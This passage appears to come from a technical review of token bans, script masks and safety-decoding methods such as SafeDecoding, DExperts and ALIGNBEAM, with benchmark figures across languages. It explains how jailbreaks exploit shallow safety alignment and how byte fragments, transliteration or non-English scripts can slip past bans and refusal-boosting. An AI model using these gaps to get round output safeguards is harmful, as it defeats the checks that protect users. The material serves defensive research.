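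Models also handle these tokens badly. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but 54.2% of polluted ones, and it could explain 88.0% of the normal tokens but 43.7% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary does not contain the polluted phrases as tokens, repeated all of them correctly. GPT-4o probably does worse on these phrases because they were common in the text used to build its vocabulary but rare in the later stages of training.

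Tokens of this kind are one case of under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in its training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find them. They looked for tokens whose stored vectors resemble those of tokens known to be unused, then prompted the model to repeat each candidate and counted it as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma had 3,161, including one that joins the Hindi words for "Hindi" and "shopping", and the smaller Llama 3 model had 556, some of them Korean. If a prompt contains such a token, the model may respond with garbled or invented text.

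Many under-trained tokens are by-products of merging. BPE keeps every intermediate token after merging it into a longer one, so a vocabulary can contain fragments that the tokenizer almost never outputs. Land and Bartolo suggest that this also explains many of the under-trained byte fragments in multi-byte scripts, although their repetition test requires readable text and therefore excludes partial characters.

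Under-trained tokens weaken word bans. The software looks up a forbidden word with the tokenizer and bans the canonical result. If that result is a token the model has barely learned to produce, the model is more likely to write the word, if at all, in smaller pieces that the ban does not cover. A developer who only checks that the listed token never appears will miss this problem.

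## Restricting output to one writing system

A model writing Korean sometimes inserts a Chinese word, and a Hebrew translation may contain a stray English word. Researchers call this language confusion. One remedy is to ban every token in the unwanted script by masking the logits of thousands of tokens. Developers use these script masks to make output reliable rather than safe, but the masks provide unusually clear evidence of how well token bans work, because it is easy to count the characters that get through.

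Language confusion is infrequent but widespread. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models translate sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translation has no Latin letters. GPT-5's chat version put at least one Chinese or Japanese character in 0.57% of responses and at least one Latin letter in 0.67%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the rates were 2.27% and 5.07%.

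### How a script mask works

The developer first labels every vocabulary entry by script, which only has to be done once. Unicode lists the script of each character, so a program can decode each token and look up its characters. *CHERRY*, a June 2026 paper on a family of Korean-language models, sorts tokens into 13 clusters this way. Its smallest model uses a vocabulary based on GPT-4's, with 9,783 added Korean tokens. The inherited part includes 2,015 tokens written entirely in foreign scripts, including 839 in Chinese characters and 729 in Cyrillic.

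The developer then decides which tokens to exempt. A strict Korean-only mask would remove digits, brackets and the marker that ends a response. *CHERRY* therefore never bans five of its clusters: code and symbols, digits, spaces, control tokens, and neutral tokens of mixed script. It also exempts byte fragments.

At runtime, each request lists the scripts it permits. At each step, the program masks every non-exempt token outside those scripts and then samples as usual. This added 11.2 microseconds per token, less than 0.25% of the time the model takes to produce one.

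The researchers tested the mask on their 1.8-billion-parameter model, generating 128 tokens per prompt. Two prompts meant to draw out Chinese were uninformative because the model wrote no Chinese characters even without the mask. In the informative test, which used a Korean prompt, a Latin-only mask reduced the number of Hangul characters from 46 to 9. The token IDs showed that the mask blocked every token containing a whole Hangul character, and that the model spelled the remaining nine characters with byte fragments, which were exempt from the mask.

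This is one probe on one small model, so the rate of nine characters out of 46 may not hold elsewhere. But it shows the under-blocking expected from the arithmetic of token bans, because some of the banned tokens' probability passes to fragments that can spell the same characters.

### Why byte fragments cannot simply be banned

Banning the fragments too would have closed this gap, but a model needs fragments to write any character without its own token, such as many emoji, rare characters in names, and some mathematical symbols. Under Llama 2's tokenizer, banning fragments would ban nearly all Odia text.

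A ban that takes effect partway through a character also produces malformed text. After the bytes E0 A4, for example, UTF-8 requires a byte between 80 and BF. If a mask blocks every token that begins with such a byte, the model has to continue with something else, such as a space, which makes the text invalid. Software usually displays the damaged part as a replacement character, �, which does not preserve the original bytes.

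Models can generate invalid UTF-8 even when no mask is applied. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible whenever a vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself, because an output consisting of that token alone is invalid. The result applies to the byte-level tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen and OpenAI's models and to the byte-fallback tokenizers of Llama 2 and Gemma 3. It does not establish how often invalid output occurs.

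GPT-4's tokenizer splits the Sanskrit अग्निमीळे (agnimīḷe, "I praise Agni"), one of the paper's examples, into twelve tokens. The fifth contains a complete sign and the first two bytes of the next letter, न (na). If a program decodes the first five tokens and the last seven separately and joins the results, that letter is lost. Four widely used programs for running models, including vLLM, had bugs of this kind when they displayed text as it arrived. The usual fix is to hold text back until a token ends where a character ends. In the paper's Serbian example, Qwen3's tokenizer splits no Cyrillic letters, so the problem doesn't arise.

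Blocking tokens in the middle of a word can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) describes a stress test that blocks a model's likely tokens to see whether it can express the same thing in other words. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell to 0.01 when the test blocked tokens in the middle of words, but was 0.81 when it blocked only tokens that begin a word, even though it intervened much more in the second case. According to the paper, masking at every step forces models to produce invalid byte sequences or repeated fragments. The test did not use script masks, so its results illustrate how fragile generation is within a word but don't measure how much a script mask would reduce accuracy.

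A compromise is to label each fragment by the characters it could be part of. The Chinese character 庄 has the bytes E5 BA 84. The fragment E5 BA can begin only the 64 code points from U+5E80 to U+5EBF, all of them Chinese characters, so Zhang and colleagues label such a fragment as Chinese or Japanese. The final byte, 84, can end characters in many scripts, so it has to be exempt.

Applying the same reasoning might have closed much of the gap in the *CHERRY* probe. Every three-byte character that begins with EB or EC is a Hangul syllable, so a Latin-only mask could ban those bytes without affecting any other script. Whether to ban a final byte depends on the bytes before it, so systems that check their rules on bytes can handle this case, but a fixed list of banned tokens can't.

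### A mask that depends on context

A fixed mask also blocks foreign words that belong in the text, such as "Python" in an Arabic sentence. Zhang and colleagues' Language Confusion Gate instead predicts which scripts are appropriate at each step. It divides the vocabulary into four families, and the table gives their sizes in Qwen3's 151,936-token vocabulary.

| Family | Contents | Tokens | Maskable |
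|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese/Japanese | Tokens with any Chinese or Japanese character | 27,658 | Yes |
| Latin | Latin letters, with or without symbols | 94,666 | Yes |
| Symbols | Punctuation, digits and fragments of uncertain script | 10,355 | No |
| Low-resource | All other scripts | 19,257 | No |

The name of the last family is misleading, since it includes the scripts of Russian, Arabic and Korean.

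The gate is a small two-layer neural network. It takes the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, and outputs a yes or no for each family. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages, leaving the model unchanged. To label the samples without human annotators, they took the model's own most likely next tokens at each step, after a correction described below, and marked a family as allowed if any of those tokens belonged to it.

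The model's own predictions can serve as labels because they nearly always include a token in the right language. At the points where Qwen3-8B might switch language, its top three predictions included such a token 99.29% of the time. However, its top prediction was in the wrong language 56.74% of the time, so always taking the most likely token does not prevent language switching.

During generation, the gate masks a family only if the model might otherwise sample from it. It always permits the family of the most recent non-symbol token. If none of the model's likely tokens belongs to a permitted family, the gate does not intervene. A 2026 conference poster by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, also titled *Language Confusion Gate*, reports that the gate adds about 0.4% more computation per step and that Qwen's production system uses it.

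The next table shows the share of translations with stray characters, before and after adding the gate, and translation quality in BLEU.

| Model | Chinese/Japanese | Latin | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% | 13.2 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% | 11.3 → 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 16.9 → 17.1 |

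These reductions are large and did not lower translation quality. Simpler remedies did far less. Explaining the problem in the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of stray Chinese and Japanese only from 4.5% to 4.2%, and always choosing the most likely token had the same effect.

The gate suppresses some legitimate mixing. Human annotators picked out cases where Qwen3-8B had used English naturally within a translation, and the gate would have blocked 13.3% of them. In a test on sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's responses with Latin letters from 46.3% to 25.9%, against 38.4% for the references. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable, partly because Claude Sonnet 4 used Latin letters in only 23.3% of its responses, but the gated rate is still about a third below that of the human translations.

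The gate also cannot separate languages that share a family, such as Spanish and English. Its exemptions let any script in the low-resource family appear anywhere, which Zhang and colleagues justify by noting that text in high-resource languages rarely drifts into low-resource ones.

### Output vectors of unequal length

The correction in the gate's training addresses an imbalance in the model's final layer. Each token i has an output vector eᵢ, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state h:

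zᵢ = h · eᵢ = ‖h‖ × ‖eᵢ‖ × cos θᵢ

‖ ‖ is a vector's length, or norm, and θᵢ is the angle between h and the token's vector. Since h is the same for every token at a given step, a token can score highly either because its vector points in nearly the same direction as h or because it is long. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of each family's tokens is among the longest 5% of vectors in the vocabulary. If length were unrelated to script, every share would be close to 5%.

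| Model | Latin | Chinese/Japanese | Low-resource family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.61% | 10.74% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.50% | 6.52% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.95% | 4.38% | 1.34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.04% | 0.94% | 2.40% |
| GPT-OSS | 7.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In all five models, the scripts in the low-resource family have a smaller share of the long vectors than of the vocabulary. Chinese and Japanese have a larger share only in the Qwen models. Long vectors can't fully explain language confusion. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has no Chinese or Japanese tokens among the longest 5% of its vectors, yet those characters appeared in 0.38% of its answers on a coding test. Zhang and colleagues add that a difference in length cannot explain mixing between English and Chinese in models where both have long vectors.

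In the poster's example from a Hebrew translation, Qwen3-8B gave the Chinese word 更加 ("more") a probability of 26.2% at one step and the most likely Hebrew token 20.4%. Their vector lengths were 1.64 and 1.07, respectively. Dividing every logit by its vector's length raised the Hebrew token to 43.8% and removed all Chinese from the top ten. Training the gate on predictions with this correction made it more accurate. With the correction, 2.0% of Qwen3-8B's translations contained stray Latin letters, compared with 6.2% without it.

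A uniform logit bias multiplies a token's odds by the same factor whatever the length of its vector, so two equally probable tokens respond equally. Vector length matters when the context changes. Suppose the hidden state has a length of 20 (an invented figure) and its cosine with each of the two vectors rises by 0.1. The Chinese token's logit rises by 3.3 and the Hebrew token's by 2.1, so a bias of −3 would cancel the rise for the Hebrew token but not for the Chinese one. A developer who sets a bias by testing it on words with long vectors may therefore suppress words in other scripts more than intended. This follows from the formula, but Zhang and colleagues did not test logit biases.

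Output vectors can also drift in direction. In *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?*, the Chinese company MiniMax investigated why one of its models put Russian characters in 47 of 100 answers to a question in Japanese. The later stages of training had included too few Japanese phrases, and the output vectors of 29.7% of Japanese tokens had turned markedly away from their original direction, compared with 3% to 5% in the other languages examined. After MiniMax added about 500 exercises in which the model copied shuffled lists covering the entire vocabulary, Russian appeared in 1 of 100 answers. The Language Confusion Gate could not have prevented this failure, because Cyrillic belongs to a family it never masks.

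The exercises were much less effective for Korean. Chinese characters still appeared in 38 of 100 Korean stories, and MiniMax tentatively attributes this to training samples that mixed the two languages.

### Weakening Chinese tokens instead of banning them

An earlier method for keeping Chinese out of Korean output changes the lengths of the vectors directly. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothie-Qwen*, shrink the output vectors of Chinese tokens once, before the model runs. In Qwen's vocabulary, they found 26,153 tokens with Chinese characters and 1,457 byte fragments. Each token gets a risk score r, which is 1 for Chinese tokens and 0 for tokens unrelated to Chinese. To score a fragment, the program combines it with, say, 100 random tokens and counts how often the result is a Chinese character. If that happens 12 times, r is 0.12. The program then multiplies the token's vector by

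S = 1 − (1 − m) × log(1 + (s − 1)r) ÷ log s

where m is the smallest multiplier allowed and s controls how strongly the method affects tokens with low scores. With the recommended values, m = 0.5 and s = 10, a Chinese token's vector shrinks to half its length, while a fragment with a risk of 0.12 keeps 84%. This grades fragments by risk instead of exempting or banning them all, although random pairing may not reflect how often a fragment spells Chinese in real text.

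Halving a token's vector halves its logit. This lowers a positive logit, for example from 10 to 5, but raises a negative one, for example from −10 to −5, which makes the token more likely. Ji and colleagues found that Chinese tokens overwhelmingly had positive logits in their model, so this rarely mattered.

They report a reduction of over 95% in unintended Chinese, but they measured it on 1,000 Korean prompts that asked for the Chinese translation of a word. On these prompts, the suppression score, where 1 means no Chinese, rose from 0.190 to 0.950. On ordinary Korean exam questions in two subjects, the score was already 0.995 and 0.990 before the change, and was 0.995 and 1.000 after it. Accuracy on the exam questions hardly changed. The experiment is good evidence that the method can suppress Chinese when a user asks for it, but little evidence that it prevents accidental drift into Chinese.

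Other methods favour the desired script instead. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) adds a fixed amount to the logit of every token whose characters all belong to the target language, and to numbers, special characters and the end marker. Llama 2's vocabulary splits Odia characters into byte fragments, which would get no boost under this rule, so the method would favour digits and ending the response over writing Odia. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) boosts the target language and penalises others, but delays both for the first few steps because early output in low-resource languages is often unstable.

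### Transliteration and useful mixing

When a user asked the *Smoothie-Qwen* model for the numbers from one to three in Chinese, it left out the suppressed characters but gave their pronunciation in Latin letters, which were permitted. Ji and colleagues suggest extending their method to profanity and slurs, where the same substitution would let the offensive words through. *CHERRY* also acknowledges that its mask does not cover foreign-language content transliterated into a permitted script. Since many people already type Hindi in Latin letters, a Latin-only mask can leave both the language and the meaning of a response unchanged.

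Script masks are popular partly because languages share tokens, while scripts are assumed not to. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, give this reason for masking scripts instead of languages. The assumption about scripts holds for tokens that contain whole characters, but byte fragments can appear in characters from several scripts.

Wang and colleagues masked scripts in models' reasoning on logic puzzles, but not in their final answers. On puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the three models tested were least accurate when they had to reason in the language's own script and did better in Latin or Chinese characters. Switching to Latin script raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%. For English, French and Chinese, reasoning in the usual script was about as accurate as reasoning without a mask, and forcing another script lowered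 accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much training data each script had. Fragmentation could also contribute, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Mixing languages can help even when both are high-resource. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that forcing a Chinese-English model to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems but raised it on a set of Chinese exam questions.

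Training can change the script a model uses without blocking any tokens. *TLPO* (2026) finds the first token in the wrong language and adjusts the model's preferences at that point. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (He, Park and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on matching chains of reasoning in several languages. The share of its reasoning in the language's own script rose from an average of 27% across four languages to 98%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 80.1% to 83.2% in Telugu and from 89.4% to 92.8% in Thai, but fell from 85.0% to 82.7% in Japanese. Reasoning in a native script therefore does not have to reduce accuracy as a native-script mask does.

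## Shifting token probabilities towards safe answers

A logit bias or a fixed mask treats a token the same way wherever it appears. Other methods recalculate the adjustment at every step, usually by comparing the main model's predictions with those of a second model trained to be safer. These methods can leave a byte fragment's probability unchanged at the start of a harmless Hindi word but lower it in the middle of an insult. How well they work in a language depends on how well the second model handles that language. Some also stop after a fixed number of tokens, which covers less text in writing systems that the tokenizer splits into more pieces.

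### Expert and anti-expert models

Krause and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, GeDi, in 2020. It uses a small language model that can predict text under either of two labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". For each possible next token, GeDi compares the probability of the resulting text under the two labels. If both labels are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) ÷ (P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic))

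If a token makes the text three times as likely under the non-toxic label as under the toxic one, the text has a 75% probability of being non-toxic. GeDi uses these values to reweight and filter the main model's next-token probabilities.

*DExperts* (2021) uses two separate models: an expert fine-tuned on non-toxic text and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic text. It adds the difference between their logits to the main model's logit for each token i:

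z′ᵢ = zᵢ + α(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)

Here z⁺ comes from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. This gives a logit bias that changes with the context. If the expert's logit for a word is 1 lower than the anti-expert's and α is 2, the bias is −2, which divides the word's odds by about 7.4.

In the original English tests, each method continued every prompt 25 times, and Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity, rated the results. With GeDi, 21.7% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. With DExperts, 12.8% did, and the text was more fluent. Small experts, at 11.8%, worked about as well as large ones. Using only the anti-expert was less effective, at 19.1%.

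The formula adds the logits of the same token from three models, so all three need the same vocabulary. How a word splits into tokens should matter less than it does with a fixed bias. The difference between two models' logits for a token is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, plus a constant that softmax cancels. The log ratios of a word's tokens add up to the log ratio for the whole word.

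Suppose the anti-expert gives an unwanted Hindi word ten times the probability that the expert does. If the word is one token, the full factor of ten applies to that token. If the word starts with the fragment E0 A4, and both models give that fragment a probability of 90%, the formula does not penalize the fragment and applies the factor of ten to the tokens after it. A fixed bias against E0 A4 would suppress most of the language. This advantage is inferred from the formula rather than shown by experiment, and it depends on both models predicting Hindi well.

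### Reducing toxicity in nine languages

*From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) tested DExperts in nine languages and five scripts and compared it with Goodtriever, which uses the same formula without expert models. Instead, Goodtriever searches collections of toxic and non-toxic text for passages similar to the output so far and uses the tokens that followed them. The main model was mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters.

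For the test, Pozzobon and colleagues translated 600 English prompts into the other languages and generated 25 continuations of each. They then averaged the highest Perspective score from each prompt's continuations. Because Perspective's scores are not comparable between languages, they reported the percentage reduction in this average relative to the unmodified model in the same language. The training comments were either originally written in each language or machine-translated from 13,000 English comments.

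| Training comments | Languages | DExperts | Goodtriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | 28% | 38% |
| Translated | The same six | 32% | 44% |
| Translated | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 13% | 31% |

Both methods reduced toxicity less in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in the other six languages, and the gap was larger for DExperts. These three languages have less training text and do not use the Latin script, so the averages alone cannot separate the effects of data and tokenization. Script did not predict the reductions well among the high-resource languages. Of these languages, with original comments, DExperts reduced toxicity most in Russian (44%), which uses Cyrillic, and least in Portuguese (16%).

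mGPT's tokenizer fragments Hindi heavily, but not Arabic or Korean. The same 10,000 non-toxic comments took 382,000 tokens in English, 426,000 in Arabic, 475,000 in Korean and 1.02 million in Hindi. An average over Arabic, Hindi and Korean could therefore hide a tokenization effect in Hindi, but fragmentation is unlikely to explain a weak result in all three.

Another experiment used translations of different English comments as training data for each language, instead of translating the same comments into every language. DExperts' reduction in Arabic, Hindi and Korean rose from 12% to 43%, higher than its 38% in the high-resource languages. The tokenizer was the same in both conditions, so most of DExperts' shortfall came from too little variety in its training examples.

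The Perspective scores have weaknesses. Translating toxic English comments lowered their scores in every language tested except Portuguese. Pozzobon and colleagues also suspect that translated training data did well partly because much of Perspective's training data was translated from English. Tokenization is less likely to distort the scores, because Perspective's newer model works without a tokenizer, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026). The survey states that uneven tokenization makes expert models less reliable, but it gives no measurements. It identifies a shortage of training data for these models as the main bottleneck, which agrees with the result for DExperts.

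### SafeDecoding

DExperts changes the wording throughout a text. For chat models, however, the safe response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training) can prevent. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SafeDecoding* that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first token, words that open a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", remain among the top candidates. Their method raises the probability of those tokens.

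The developer first creates an expert by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the model's own refusals. Xu and colleagues gave each model 36 harmful questions, sampled two answers to each, and used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals. Fine-tuning took less than a minute. The expert has the same vocabulary as the original model.

When a user sends a prompt, both models rank the possible next tokens. The program takes the top k tokens from each ranking and increases k until the two lists share at least five. Only the shared tokens remain as candidates, which is meant to exclude text that is improbable under either model.

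The program then combines the two models' probabilities for each candidate x:

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the original model's probability and p′ the expert's. The formula gives the original model's probabilities when α is 0 and the expert's when α is 1. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two models' probabilities. Some results can then be negative, so the program must set them to zero before rescaling the rest to add up to 100%. The table shows an invented example.

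| Candidate | Original model | Expert | Formula, α = 3 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 70% | 2% | −134% | 0% |
| Here | 15% | 1% | −27% | 0% |
| I | 8% | 80% | 224% | 85% |
| Sorry | 4% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| As | 1% | 4% | 10% | 4% |

The program does this for only the first two output tokens, and then the original model continues alone. This adds little computing time (7% for one model and 3% for another) and limits unnecessary refusals. The expert made from Vicuna, an early open chat model, often refused harmless requests when used alone. It scored 3.46 on a ten-point test of general helpfulness, compared with 6.70 for Vicuna itself and 6.63 for Vicuna with SafeDecoding.

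In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters against six published jailbreak methods. They measured the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

| Model | Without SafeDecoding | With SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 40–100% | 0–9% |
| Llama 2 | 0–32% | 0–4% |
| Dolphin (an uncensored model) | 82–100% | 24–100% |

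The method is much weaker on Dolphin, which had little refusal behaviour to amplify. In 31 of 250 responses, a model began with a refusal but then answered the request.

These rates come from English tests. A program counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed English list, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", so it would have counted a refusal in Hindi as unsafe. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how harmful each response was, which does not depend on the list.

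A brief search of the literature found no tests of SafeDecoding in languages other than English, so its effect in Hindi, Korean or Odia is unknown.

A successor, *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), replaces the full-sized expert with a much smaller model, so that the expert can also speed up generation. For example, it pairs a fine-tuned 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which uses the same vocabulary. Putting the small expert directly into SafeDecoding's formula failed because a high α severely reduced the quality of ordinary answers, while a low α did not make the model safe enough. The method therefore switches between two ways of combining the models during generation.

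### Why the first few tokens matter

SafeDecoding can stop after two tokens because safety training has most of its effect at the start of a response. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes a model's predictions almost only in the first few output tokens. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment. The training mostly teaches the model to open with a refusal. Ma, Liu and colleagues explain in *SHALLOWDEFEND* (2026) that once a response has begun by complying, the predictions of the models with and without safety training converge again.

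Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested how the number of mixed tokens affects ALIGNBEAM, a method that mixes a safer model's predictions into the start of a response. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests in English, the model refused 30.4% of requests with ALIGNBEAM's other components running but no tokens mixed. Mixing three tokens raised this to 92.7%. Mixing more than six added only about four percentage points on AdvBench and a second benchmark combined.

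The number of mixed tokens needed varies between models, even in English. A model specialised in mathematics needed 20, because with six it began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer.

### What two tokens cover in English and Hindi

In the English refusal "I cannot help with this", the negative word "cannot" is the second token. A Hindi refusal can start with an apology, क्षमा करें (kṣamā kareṁ, "forgive me"), or with a full sentence, मैं इसमें मदद नहीं कर सकता (maiṁ ismeṁ madad nahīṁ kar saktā, "I can't help with this"). The table shows what SafeDecoding's two tokens would cover in each case. The fourth row uses the toy vocabulary from the first section after three merges, in which E0 A4 is one token.

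| Opening | Tokenizer | Text in the first two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot help with this | One token per word | "I cannot" |
| क्षमा करें | One token per word | The whole phrase |
| मैं इसमें मदद नहीं कर सकता | One token per word | मैं इसमें ("I", "with this") |
| Either Hindi opening | Toy vocabulary | The first letter, क or म |
| Either Hindi opening | One token per byte | Two of the three bytes of that letter |

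When the vocabulary contains whole Hindi words, SafeDecoding covers as much of the apology as it would in English. It covers less of the full sentence than in English because of Hindi grammar, not tokenization. The negative word, नहीं (nahīṁ), comes fourth, and the first three words also begin मैं इसमें मदद कर सकता हूँ, "I can help with this", so the first two tokens cannot determine which sentence the model writes.

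When the tokenizer spells characters from bytes, two tokens are too few to spell either opening. In the toy vocabulary, a refusal and a compliant answer are both likely to begin with E0 A4, so the two models give it largely similar probabilities and the formula changes little. At the second token, the expert may favour क, the first letter of क्षमा, while the original model favours ह, the first letter of हाँ (hāṁ, "yes"). SafeDecoding can then select क, but many ordinary Hindi words start with that letter, so the original model can still answer the request.

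With one token per byte, the apology takes 28 tokens, and the sentences for "I can't help" and "I can help" first differ at the 39th token. A developer could run the expert for more steps, but Xu and colleagues warn that using it at every step could make a model slow and cause it to refuse too often.

Llama 2, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, would have this problem in Odia, which its tokenizer splits into single bytes. With GPT-4o's vocabulary, Hindi would be much closer to the English case.

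One way to avoid the problem is to have the model decide whether to comply before it replies. Ma and colleagues trained models to assess the user's intent, write COMPLY or REFUSE, and then respond. In tests with harmful requests spread over several messages, this raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also raised the refusal rate on one set of harmless requests from 10.0% to 20.4%. The label would use the same tokens whatever the language of the reply, but the harmful training conversations were built from AdvBench's English requests.

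### An expert that learned to refuse in English

SafeDecoding's expert model learns from at most 72 refusals, all in English. The formula's effect on a Hindi conversation depends on how the expert responds to a harmful request in Hindi.

The expert might begin its refusal in English. For example, it might give "I" a probability of 60% when the original model gives it 0.5%. If "I" is among the shared candidates, the formula gives it a value of 179% before rescaling, which will usually make it the most likely token. The user then gets a safe refusal in English, which they may not be able to read.

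If the expert has also learned to refuse in Hindi, SafeDecoding raises the probability of the first tokens of a Hindi refusal, and the result depends on how much of the refusal those tokens cover. A third possibility is that fine-tuning on English refusals hardly changed the expert's behaviour in Hindi. Then p′ and p are nearly equal, so the formula returns roughly the original probabilities and the method offers no protection. No one has published measurements of how often each case occurs.

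### Carrying safety scores between vocabularies

DExperts and SafeDecoding cannot combine models from different families, because token 500 in one vocabulary has nothing to do with token 500 in another. ALIGNBEAM gets around this by converting tokens to text. At each mixed step, it takes the 50 most likely tokens of the safer model (the anchor), decodes each one to text, and tokenizes that text with the main model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, the method gives it the value

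f = α × anchor's probability + (1 − α) × main model's probability

With α at 0.5, if the anchor gives a token a probability of 80% and the main model gives it 5%, the mixed probability is 42.5% before rescaling. The default version drops an anchor token if its text takes several tokens in the main model's vocabulary. This happened to about 12% of the anchor's tokens when the models came from different families. By default, ALIGNBEAM starts three responses and mixes the two models' probabilities for the first six tokens of each. The main model then finishes the responses, and a small judge model chooses the safest.

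Across five main models, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the anchor, the average refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. On a set of more elaborate jailbreaks, it rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Part of the improvement came from generating several responses and choosing between them. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with a version that had no safety training, much of the gain remained. The safety-trained anchor added a further 25 points or so. Llama 3.1 8B also refused 40.0% of one set of harmless requests, up from 5.6%.

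The 12% comes from English benchmarks and could be very different in a script that the two tokenizers split differently. If the anchor has a whole Hindi word as one token and the main model splits it into four, ALIGNBEAM drops the word. A second version of the method keeps the first of the four tokens. If that token is the bytes E0 A4, which begin almost every Hindi word, the anchor's preference for one word becomes a preference for almost any Hindi word.

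Byte fragments are also difficult to convert because most software decodes a lone fragment to the replacement character �. The conversion loses the fragment unless the program handles such tokens separately.

The blended list contains only tokens that the anchor proposed and that remained after the conversion. If the anchor's most likely tokens are Hindi fragments but the remaining tokens are mostly English words, rescaling gives those English words most of the probability. ALIGNBEAM could then switch the language of the response for a reason unrelated to safety. This possibility follows from the published procedure, but the main results include no test of it.

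### Fixed scores for every token

Two methods from 2026 calculate a score or bias for every token in advance and use no second model during generation. They therefore need little compute to run, but the precomputed values apply to only one vocabulary.

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, describe SWAI, which derives its scores from labelled English text. To steer a model towards polite writing, for example, it counts how often each token appears in polite requests and in all the others. The score is

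score = (log odds in target text − log odds in other text) ÷ √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the token's counts in the two sets, after a small correction for rare tokens. The division lowers the scores of tokens with too few examples to be reliable. At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. Each of these becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to the other 50. Some watermarks also add a fixed bias to part of the vocabulary, though they choose the tokens with a secret key.

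SWAI controlled reading level well. A judge model assigned 84.5% of its texts to the intended level, compared with 39.0% for GeDi and 35.1% for DExperts. Its lead on toxicity was small: 78.3% of its texts matched the requested label, compared with 76.9% for DExperts. The toxicity test counted toxic text as correct when the requested label was "toxic", so it shows that SWAI can steer a model in either direction but does not measure how much SWAI reduces toxicity.

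Words that merely appear near abuse also get high scores. The tokens most typical of toxic text include "black", "woman" and "she" as well as insults. The list also includes the letter "f" after a space, which scores higher than several complete insults. Steering away from toxic text would make all these tokens less likely in harmless sentences too.

Fragmentation would make such scores much less informative. Suppose an insult appears 90 times in 100,000 tokens of toxic text and 10 times in the same amount of other text. As a single token, it scores about 6.6. If it splits into fragments that each appear another 5,000 times in each set, as parts of ordinary words, each fragment scores about 0.8. SWAI can then hardly detect the insult, even though it is just as typical of toxic text as before.

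An and colleagues tested SWAI only on English datasets. To make a table for Hindi, a developer would need labelled Hindi text and would have to repeat the count for each tokenizer. An English table would give most Hindi tokens a score of zero because they do not appear in it. English tokens with positive scores would then rank above those Hindi tokens, so SWAI would push a Hindi response towards English whenever such English tokens were among the top 100.

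*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* learns its biases from the model's own answers instead of labelled text. The program samples answers, scores each one, and estimates how much each token contributes to a good score. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its internals. For Llama 3.1 8B, it produces a fixed list of about 128,000 biases, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the developer applies at every step. The list raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 30.3% to 33.1% and, in a separate experiment, shortened answers by about 8%. The experiments used English benchmarks and covered mathematics, scientific reasoning and answer length, but not safety.

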